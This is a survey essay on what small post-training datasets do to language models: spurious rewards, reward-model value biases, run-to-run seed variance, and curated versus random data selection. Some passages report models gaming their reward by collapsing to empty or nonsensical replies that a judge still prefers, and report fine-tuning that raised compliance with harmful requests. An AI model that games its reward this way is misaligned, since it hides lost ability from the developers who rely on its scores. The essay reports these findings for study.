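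The numbers are only upper limits, since someone may yet find shorter programs. They also leave out the standard software libraries and, more importantly here, the work of finding the program. If seven experts spend a year debating which examples to write, the measure counts only the examples. It counts those as less than their full length, because the model is used to compress them and text it predicts well takes up few bits.

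Vergara-Browne and colleagues also set no threshold below which a change counts as superficial, and a short program can have a large effect. For example, an instruction to answer only in French changes every word the model writes. The 4,358-bit figure is good evidence that the base model supplied most of the mathematics. But it doesn't show that any other 4,358 bits would have worked, and someone evaluating a curated feedback set needs to know whether they would.

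### The same training on different models

If the results of training depend mostly on the base model, the same training should have different effects on different models. The clearest demonstrations come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks each answer instead of a human.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct check with progressively worse ones. At the extreme, they ignored the answer and gave each one a reward with a probability of one half. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics:

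| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly showed little change or got worse with the same random rewards, though OLMo improved clearly when training rewarded correct answers.

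The experiment shows that the effect of a very small dataset can be overestimated without a control. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with a correct label, a method from earlier work, raised its score by 26.0 points. The random-reward control suggests that most of this gain came from what Qwen would have done anyway, rather than from the chosen example. On other model families, the single-problem method often produced no gain.

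Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen's tendency to reason in Python code. Before training, the model used code to work through 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more, and prompting the model to use code also raised its score.

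Researchers still disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a good habit. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and can favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this because none of its training datasets appear among Qwen's listed sources. *Spurious Rewards* is also one of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised for low starting scores, and its own researchers found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise Qwen's score before training. On a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4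 and +4.5 points.

Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on simple arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

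In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from shortly afterwards, when the model had been trained on only about 0.1% more text, though of higher quality. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The data was identical within each comparison, so the difference must come from the model. But results varied hugely between runs, and even among checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

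Mao and colleagues then removed the questions too, replacing each with random fragments of text but keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. For this model, the useful part of the training data was apparently the reminder of what kind of task it faced.

Base models also differ in how well they withstand bad data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% on clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

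### Data that fits the model

The results so far come from training with rewards, but the effect of training on written answers also depends on the model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected many answers from several language models for each of about 80,000 reasoning problems and filtered out the wrong ones. For each problem, they kept the answers to which the model they were about to train already assigned the highest probability.

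Llama3.1-8B averaged 41.5 on coding and mathematics tests after training on answers chosen to fit it. It averaged 38.8 with answers from the much larger Llama3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 with three times as many answers picked at random. Mistral-7B averaged 36.3 with answers chosen to fit it, and 32.7 with either alternative.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fitting the data to the model matters more than finding the best possible answers. Their datasets were far larger than a curated feedback set, and the answers were machine-written solutions to problems with checkable results, so the finding may not hold for a few hundred human judgments about tone. If it does, a dataset's quality depends on the model it is used to train. An expert's excellent answer might teach a particular model less than a plainer one that the model could almost have written itself.

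### What reward models inherit

Preference data has a similar problem, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer.

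The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about love and relationships. One developer trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Llama version's highest-scoring answer was a form of "Freedom", and the Gemma version's was a form of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pre-trained.

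They then trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same data and settings for each base and varying the source and quantity of preferences between runs. The difference kept appearing and was "surprisingly durable". One of their datasets held about 77,000 preferences, so a few hundred judgments would probably do even less to remove the difference.

This matters for small datasets because a reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. When a few hundred judgments don't cover an answer, its score comes largely from the base model, and a developer could easily wrongly assume that it reflects the annotators' values. But the experiments tested one-word answers, found moderate average differences, and didn't show how much of the bias would reach a language model trained on these rewards.

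### Headroom

A base model that already behaves well has little headroom, which may explain the mixed results of a recent replication.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI describes adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. Training on health scenarios alone improved results in unrelated areas such as deception.

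OpenAI did not release its data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own version for *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026) from synthetic scenarios, again without human judgments. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model improved in areas outside its training data and on general alignment benchmarks, and became harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. The effects were much weaker on two other models, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron and Inkling 2 Small.

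Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons. The newer models may have had less room to improve, or the synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach them anything. The first implies that the models didn't need the training, while the second implies that better training would have worked. The models also differ in other ways, including size. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters in total, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), roughly thirty times as many as GPT-OSS-20B.

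One way to allow for headroom is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible. A rise from 90% to 95% then counts the same as a rise from 50% to 75%, because each closes half the gap. In the PALMS ratings, terrorism started highest and gained least, but headroom can't explain why it gained so much less than health, which started almost as high. Training closed about 76% of the gap on health and 12% on terrorism.

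Plenty of headroom also doesn't guarantee that a model will improve. Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints each had 96.5 points still to gain, yet one ended far ahead of the other. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* likewise reports, from a controlled comparison in August 2026, that headroom alone did not predict where reinforcement learning would help. The starting score limits the possible gain, but how much of it a model achieves depends on what the model has learned that the score doesn't measure.

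### Where the superficial account falls short

Critics of the superficial account reply that post-training adds more than style. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much more. They trained only the last layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had fully post-trained. The last layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, so this training could change which words the model chose, but not how it processed the text before choosing them.

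The results for the 7-billion-parameter model also include two cheaper methods, a prompt containing a few examples and training on LIMA:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved | Unsafe answers to harmful questions | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Prompt with a few examples | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| Trained on LIMA | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
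| Last layer trained to imitate the chat version | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

Changing only the last layer removed all the unsafe answers. Averaged over this model and a larger one, it also recovered 78% of the chat version's gain in truthfulness, but only 58% of its gain in mathematics. In one example about the cost of pastries, the model with the new last layer set out the right steps in the chat version's tidy style, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

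Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no natural reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial. When they trained only that layer, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, while other programs were short and did much better on the same kind of mathematics. So the gap Chen and colleagues found may reflect the limits of training the last layer more than the limits of what the base model knew. The chat version's better arithmetic could still come from an ability learned in pre-training that training the last layer alone doesn't bring out.

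The LIMA row is stronger evidence against the conclusion that the choice of data hardly matters. Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the base model's share of unsafe answers from 66% to 84%, while Meta's post-training of the same model reduced it to zero. The base model could evidently learn either to comply or to refuse. Pre-training may supply both behaviours, but the later training data determined which one users would see.

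Training that makes an existing behaviour reliable therefore has a real effect, even if it teaches the model nothing new. A model that gives safe medical advice in one reply out of twenty has the ability in some sense, but no hospital could use it. The effect Δ includes all of such a change because it compares models' behaviour, not their knowledge. The superficial alignment hypothesis is relevant to how to describe that effect and whether a simpler method would have produced it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers without any training, so a dataset that did the same would add little. But the prompt raised truthfulness by only 7 points, compared with 34 for the chat version, so a good dataset could add much more there.

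## The view that many reported gains are within run-to-run noise

Sceptics suspect that many reported gains are just variation between training runs, whereas supporters of small datasets and supporters of the base model mostly take the gains at face value and disagree about their cause. Training is expensive, so most researchers train one model per dataset, and a developer who trained twice on the same data might see a difference as large as the gain they announced. Sceptics can accept that small datasets have effects, but they think researchers usually can't tell what those effects are from one run per dataset.

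### Where the randomness enters

*Seed variance* starts with the training run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where language models get their cognitive biases, notes that a seed affects fine-tuning through the initial values of the weights and the order of the examples.

The base model's weights are the same at the start of every run, but many training methods add new weights. The popular LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the base model and trains small matrices alongside it, some of which start with random values. Older models such as BERT needed a new final layer for each task, and that layer also started with random values.

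The order of the examples matters because training adjusts the weights after every batch, so each batch acts on a model that earlier batches have changed. Developers also tend to raise the learning rate at the beginning of training and lower it towards the end, so an example in the last batch may change the model less than it would have in the middle.

The finished model also adds randomness when it answers. A chat model normally picks each word at random, favouring more probable ones, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time. Setting its *temperature* to zero makes it always pick the most probable word. This removes most of the randomness, but few people use a chat model that way.

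Even then, hardware can change the answer. Graphics processors add up many rounded numbers, and the order of the additions can slightly change the total. If two words are almost equally probable, that can be enough to swap their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then be very different.

It helps to keep training and answering apart. Suppose the scores of identically trained models have a standard deviation of σ_train, and repeated tests of one finished model have a standard deviation of σ_answer. If someone trains *n* models and tests each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is:

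$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{K}\right)$$

Say σ_train is 4 points and σ_answer is 5. One test of one model then has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Testing the same model ten times brings that down to 4.3, and testing it a thousand times only brings it down to 4.0. To do better, someone has to train another model. (The formula ignores the luck of which questions are on the test.)

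### Are small datasets noisier?

Small datasets could plausibly make results vary more from run to run. Three passes through 500 examples in batches of 16 come to only about 94 updates, which leaves little time to recover from a bad start. Each example also has more influence than it would in a larger dataset. In PALMS, OpenAI's dataset of 80 written answers, each answer was more than 1% of the training set, so one strange answer could affect the result.

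The classic evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers mostly used for classification. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds.

| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 6.9 |
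| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 6.1 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 10.1 |
| Is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 0.28 |

The random initial weights of the new layer and the order of the examples contributed about equally to the spread, even though that layer held only 0.0006% of the model's parameters. Part of the spread on the three smaller datasets came from failed runs that did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

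Dodge and colleagues also showed how much a researcher can gain by picking a lucky run. Their best BERT runs scored about 7 points higher than earlier published BERT results on two of the tasks, and higher than XLNet, a newer model, on the paraphrase and grammar tasks. A developer who trains a few times and reports the best result gets the same kind of gain on a smaller scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 4 points, picking the best run therefore adds roughly 3 points with three runs and 6 with ten.

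Results in the table appear noisier on the small datasets, but this may be partly because the four tasks also differ in difficulty and in how they are scored. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, ran a better test by cutting three datasets down to 1,000 random examples and training BERT with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, the spread returned almost to its full-dataset level, with one failed run on one dataset and none on the other two.

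They concluded that stability depends on the number of training steps rather than the number of examples. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers were close to zero, so training got stuck near the start. Starting with smaller updates, or training longer at a lower learning rate, made the results much more stable, although models trained on fewer examples were still worse on average. For BERT, then, the extra noise from a small dataset came largely from the training settings, and a developer could fix it without collecting more data.

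It is less clear how far this carries over to current models.

 

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice, with between 50 and 5,000 examples. They repeated everything with two other seeds, which also changed the examples the model saw. The median gap in accuracy between the original run and a rerun was 2.8 points with 50 examples and about 1 point with 5,000. But the gap was already 2.6 points with no training, so most of the noise at 50 examples may have come from the testing rather than the small dataset.

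Wrong labels can make the results depend far more on the random seed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training Llama 2 on a classification task after flipping 40% of the labels. With one seed the model lost no performance, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. The suggested explanation is that this much noise puts the model near a tipping point, where the seed determines the outcome. Training on a small set of judgments on which people strongly disagree could conceivably be as sensitive to the seed, although 40% is a high rate of wrong labels.

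### Five conclusions that did not survive a rerun

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* how this kind of noise misled them. They were teaching open models to reason in Greek, using 59,107 questions with mostly machine-written reasoning. On a Greek test of 1,000 questions, the best of their 15 trained versions of Qwen3.6 scored 76.5, slightly below the untrained model's 77.2. They blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more versions of it.

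Then they trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed:

| Measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers missing the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models always took the most probable next word, so the 7.7-point spread came from training, not from sampling. The usual margin of error for a test of this size was ±3.4 points, which accounts only for the chance selection of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation between training runs at roughly twice that margin.

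After the rerun, the researchers could no longer support five conclusions they had already written down. Those conclusions were based on differences that seemed to come from better data selection, a better corpus and a changed training schedule, but all of the differences were smaller than 7.7 points. The changes might still have helped a little, but the researchers couldn't tell from one run of each.

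Three runs are too few to measure noise well, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs gave nearly identical results, so the third looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. In that run, the model often left out the required answer line, so it may have lost some points because of formatting.

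One effect on accuracy was statistically significant until the analysis allowed for the runs having used different versions of the data. Models trained only on the reasoning examples averaged 73.6 over six runs, while models that were then also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7 over nine. The gap of 6.9 points is smaller than the spread between seeds, but across fifteen runs a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Allowing for the data versions left few valid comparisons, and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.125).

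Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, reports a similar experience with a Turkish chat model of 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness with an LLM judge. That spread is nearly as wide as the range across the last fourteen versions of the model, which used different recipes and scored from 75 to 82. On a test of whether the model remembers the user's name after a long story, the same three seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times. Teke concludes that two seeds are not enough to distinguish a recipe's effect from chance at this scale.

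The Turkish recipe the developer released used 154,506 conversations, and the Greek one also used a fairly large dataset. So a large dataset doesn't protect against seed variance.

### Seeds and safety

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to carry out harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably researchers can measure this effect. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers from one of two public datasets, and repeated each combination of model and dataset with five different seeds. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it carried out.

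In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Some of that difference may come from the sampling of answers. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same finished model five times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A developer who trained one model with a new safety dataset and one without it could easily mistake a 9-point difference for an improvement due to the dataset.

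But the main finding, that fine-tuning on either dataset made both open models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. As a control, the researchers had Llama answer the training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds. These models were much less harmful than the ones trained on the original answers, which suggests that most of the harm came from the content or format of the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

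In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) divide the variance in overall refusal rates among 150 small models between three sources. They attribute 49% to the pretraining data (interval 12–70%), 32% to the base model (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%), though these intervals are wide.

### Gains that shrank on retesting

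Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied noise in published results on mathematics. They tested models that other people had released, running each one many times under the same conditions without retraining it. Their results therefore cover only the noise that comes from sampling answers and from hardware.

AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Across 20 repeated runs, scores on AIME and a similar 40-problem test had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even when scores were averaged over several seeds.

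Several of the published gains came from reinforcement learning on one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which averaged 28.7 over ten runs of AIME 2024. Three models trained this way, called Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15% over it on several benchmarks. In repeated runs of AIME 2024, they averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, and none of the differences from the original model was statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0 and was the only one in this group with solid improvements across the benchmarks.

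Other gains were real. Reinforcement learning on models without much earlier post-training often produced clear improvements, and so did supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models. OpenThinker, for example, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on the newer AIME 2025. Sampling noise is very unlikely to produce gains that large.

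Still, each of these released models comes from one training run. Testing it ten times gives a good estimate of how well *that model* does, but doesn't show whether the same recipe with a new seed would produce a model as good, which anyone who wants to credit the dataset needs to know.

### Effects that are bigger than the noise

Reruns do not always change the answer. Je and Raffel measured how quickly a model learned each of 30 tasks. For each task, they plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, with accuracy scaled so that 0 was the untrained model's score and 1 was the best score they thought it could reach. The area under this curve was their measure of learning speed, and it ranged from 0.165 for the slowest task to 0.770 for the fastest. When they repeated the training with two other seeds, the median change in area was −0.006 for one seed and −0.017 for the other.

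Much of that stability comes from averaging. Each curve combines seven training runs, and the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run. If accuracy fell when they added more data, they used the earlier, higher figure. Taking the median over 30 tasks also hides large changes on individual tasks and lets rises and falls cancel out. Individual accuracies still varied by 1 to 3 points between seeds. A developer who compares two datasets with one run each on one test gets none of this smoothing.

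Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can also have similar average scores but answer individual questions differently. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured both the overall scores of fine-tuned models and how often models with different seeds gave the same answer to the same question, and found significant variation in both. If the behaviour of interest is how a model handles a few particular requests, the overall score may not reveal that two runs disagree on them.

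Some effects are much larger than the variation between seeds. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning the small model GPT-2 to shift its preference between two ways of building a sentence, such as "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book". Over five seeds, training meant to strengthen the preference raised the measure by 0.66 to 0.84, while in the control arm it changed by between −0.02 and +0.06.

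The Greek experiment also had an effect like this. Before training, none of 1,000 pieces of reasoning was in Greek, and the typical one was about 1,010 words long. After training, the models from all three seeds reasoned in Greek, typically in 132 to 152 words. Accuracy varied too much between seeds to be a useful measure, but the behaviour that the training was for barely varied. Likewise, Teke's Turkish model refused 34 of 64 requests about dangerous substances at first and all 64 once the training data covered them properly, and this held across seeds.

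In the Greek and Turkish cases, the new data filled a gap. One model had never reasoned in Greek, and the other had been trained on too few kinds of dangerous request. When a curated feedback set fills such a gap, the effect may show in every run. But when a set is supposed to raise a win rate from 50% to 54% on a model that already behaves well, the expected change is about the size of the run-to-run noise.

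## Whether careful selection beats a random sample of the same size

Suppose a developer scores 100,000 training examples, keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring, and finds that a model trained on them beats one trained on the whole pool. The improvement could come from careful selection or just from using a smaller dataset, since 1,000 examples chosen at random might also have beaten the whole pool. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs to compare the first model with one trained on a random sample of 1,000.

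The selected and random sets have the same size and source, and much the same format, which avoids the mismatch between training sets in PALMS. But their formats can still differ. For example, if the selection rule favours long answers, the selected set may beat the random one because its answers are longer.

Results vary between random samples as well as between training seeds, so a fair test needs several random samples. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) calls random selection a "strong and essential baseline". *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) describes the precaution of comparing methods only on datasets where fine-tuning raises the score by at least 10 points. No choice of examples can help much on a dataset where training has little effect.

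### Replications from 2024

After LIMA, researchers built many automatic methods for finding small, good subsets of large, noisy collections. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested four of these methods on four collections, selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples to train LLaMA-7B. Alpagasus keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 scores highest, and Longest keeps the longest answers. Cherry picks examples where seeing the instruction does little to help a model predict the answer. DEITA scores examples for quality and skips any too similar to those already chosen. Diddee and Ippolito used three random samples as the baseline.

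Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judges answers to general requests, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, Cherry was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who relied on a pilot at the smaller size would have chosen the wrong method for the larger one.

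Results also varied by benchmark. Random samples did worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but were competitive on an average of seven tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval were only weakly related to scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions. Developers who can choose among benchmarks have a good chance of finding one where their method wins.

One result does favour selection. Diddee and Ippolito also drew samples from the examples in each collection that no method had picked. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most tests, so the methods were finding useful examples. But an ordinary random sample apparently contains enough of them, and drawing one costs almost nothing. Running Cherry on Dolly cost about $32 in rented computing, while training on all of Dolly cost about $5.

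Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used much larger pools, with over a million examples in OpenHermes 2.5 and about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them. They ran each method once per model and pool, and drew five random samples for comparison. The table counts how many of the six methods had an average score above, within or below the range of those five samples:

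| Model and pool | Range of five random samples | Best method | Above | Within | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If selection made no difference, a method would beat all five random samples one time in six, or about 4 times in 24 comparisons. It happened 5 times, never by as much as a full point. The methods did worse than all five samples 10 times, so some of them may do harm. (Methods in the same row share their random samples, which makes this a rough guide.)

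Xia and colleagues also report a significance test in which every p-value was above 0.05, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds. A one-sided test of one run against five can't produce a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17), however good the method is. Their test seems to have used more numbers, because comparing a method's seven scores (six benchmark scores and their average) with the 35 scores from the random runs reproduces the published values for two of the methods on Llama3-8B and OpenHermes, 0.77 and 0.39.

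But such a test mixes scores from different benchmarks, and these scores ranged from 39 to 65 for the random runs alone, so the differences between benchmarks hide the differences between methods. On the same data, a method that beat the random average by 5 points on every benchmark would still have a p-value of about 0.09. The ranges in the table are better evidence that the methods had no large advantage.

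Xia and colleagues think the methods fail because they reduce variety. One method, which picks the answers that are hardest for a model to predict, averaged 47.6 with Llama3-8B on OpenHermes. When the researchers made it choose from every cluster of similar examples, its average rose to 52.5, close to the random samples' 53.0. A simpler rule, choosing by length within each cluster, beat every random sample with Llama3-8B on both pools but gave ordinary results with Qwen2-7B.

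Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compared selected data with a random sample in their Greek experiment. Smaller datasets had seemed better in their earlier results, but those datasets came from different versions of the corpus. For this comparison, they ranked 62,562 pieces of reasoning by how well structured they were and kept the top quarter, predicting that it would beat a random quarter by more than 2 points. The selected quarter scored 69.5, the random quarter 69.0 and the full set 69.5. Scores varied enough between seeds that the experiment can't rule out a real gain of a point or two.

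### Choosing pairs during training

A developer can also select data while the model is training. In *online* DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels pairs of them, and the model trains on the labels before writing more. Labels cost money, so developers use *active selection* to try to find the pairs most worth labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with picking pairs at random.

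Their active method first picks the prompts where the model is least certain what to write. It then picks the pairs with the widest gap in *m*(*y*), the DPO loss's measure of how much more likely an answer has become. Both methods received the same number of labels. The researchers trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following general instructions, using 10,000 examples for each goal. The six judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each setting, the judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model with its starting version. Every result is an average over three seeds.

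Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of goal, judge and model. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting version after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection, which is no improvement on the starting version. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the largest gap was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B won 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. Active selection did better in some other settings, including for all three models trained on general instructions when the judge was Skywork, a strong reward model. But each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

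Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model has just written all the candidate answers, so almost any pair is relevant to its current behaviour. They tested only one active method, and another that selected more varied pairs might do better.

### Win rates that rise while ability falls

Oh and colleagues also tracked general ability, measured as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy sometimes fell while the win rate rose. After harmlessness training on random pairs with DeBERTa as judge, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 97.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With active selection, its win rate was 96.7% and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

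In the worst cases, the model stopped answering. During one harmlessness run with Gemma-2B and a safety-focused reward model called Beaver, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty and therefore harmless, and Beaver preferred them to the original model's replies more than 70% of the time. A model that collapsed with DeBERTa as judge answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election hadn't been rigged. A study that reported only win rates would have counted these runs as successes.

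Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. In harmlessness training with random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa. The losses with random pairs varied greatly between seeds because some runs collapsed and others didn't.

But the protection was unreliable. When trained on general instructions with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with both methods. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of 9 points or more occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. This is some evidence of a benefit, but three seeds per combination are too few to estimate how often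 such rare failures happen.

### Studies in which selection won

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the hardest 10% of pairs in four preference datasets. To measure difficulty, they took a model that had already been through DPO and calculated the difference *m*(*y_w*) − *m*(*y_l*) for each pair. A small difference means that DPO had done little to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. They then trained another model on the hard pairs and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, with GPT-4o as judge:

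| Dataset | Before DPO | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 2.57 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 2.57 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.57 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 2.57 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.74 |

The hardest 10% beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons, counting the unadjusted win rates too. But a random 10% also beat it in four of the eight, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence that the selection helped. Random pairs alone produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement over the starting model. Selection added 0.9 to 1.3 points, and Qi and colleagues report no repeated seeds or repeated random draws that would show whether this gain was due to chance. However, selection did better than random choice on all four datasets.

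Selection helped more in training reward models. The hardest 10% beat a random 10% by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer, and by 2.5 points on a set of human judgments from Anthropic. Length explains only part of this, since choosing the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs gave about a quarter of the gain. The hardest 10% beat the full dataset on only one of the four main datasets. A rival method that prefers pairs with a *large* margin also beat random selection on all four, though it never did so in the length-adjusted DPO results.

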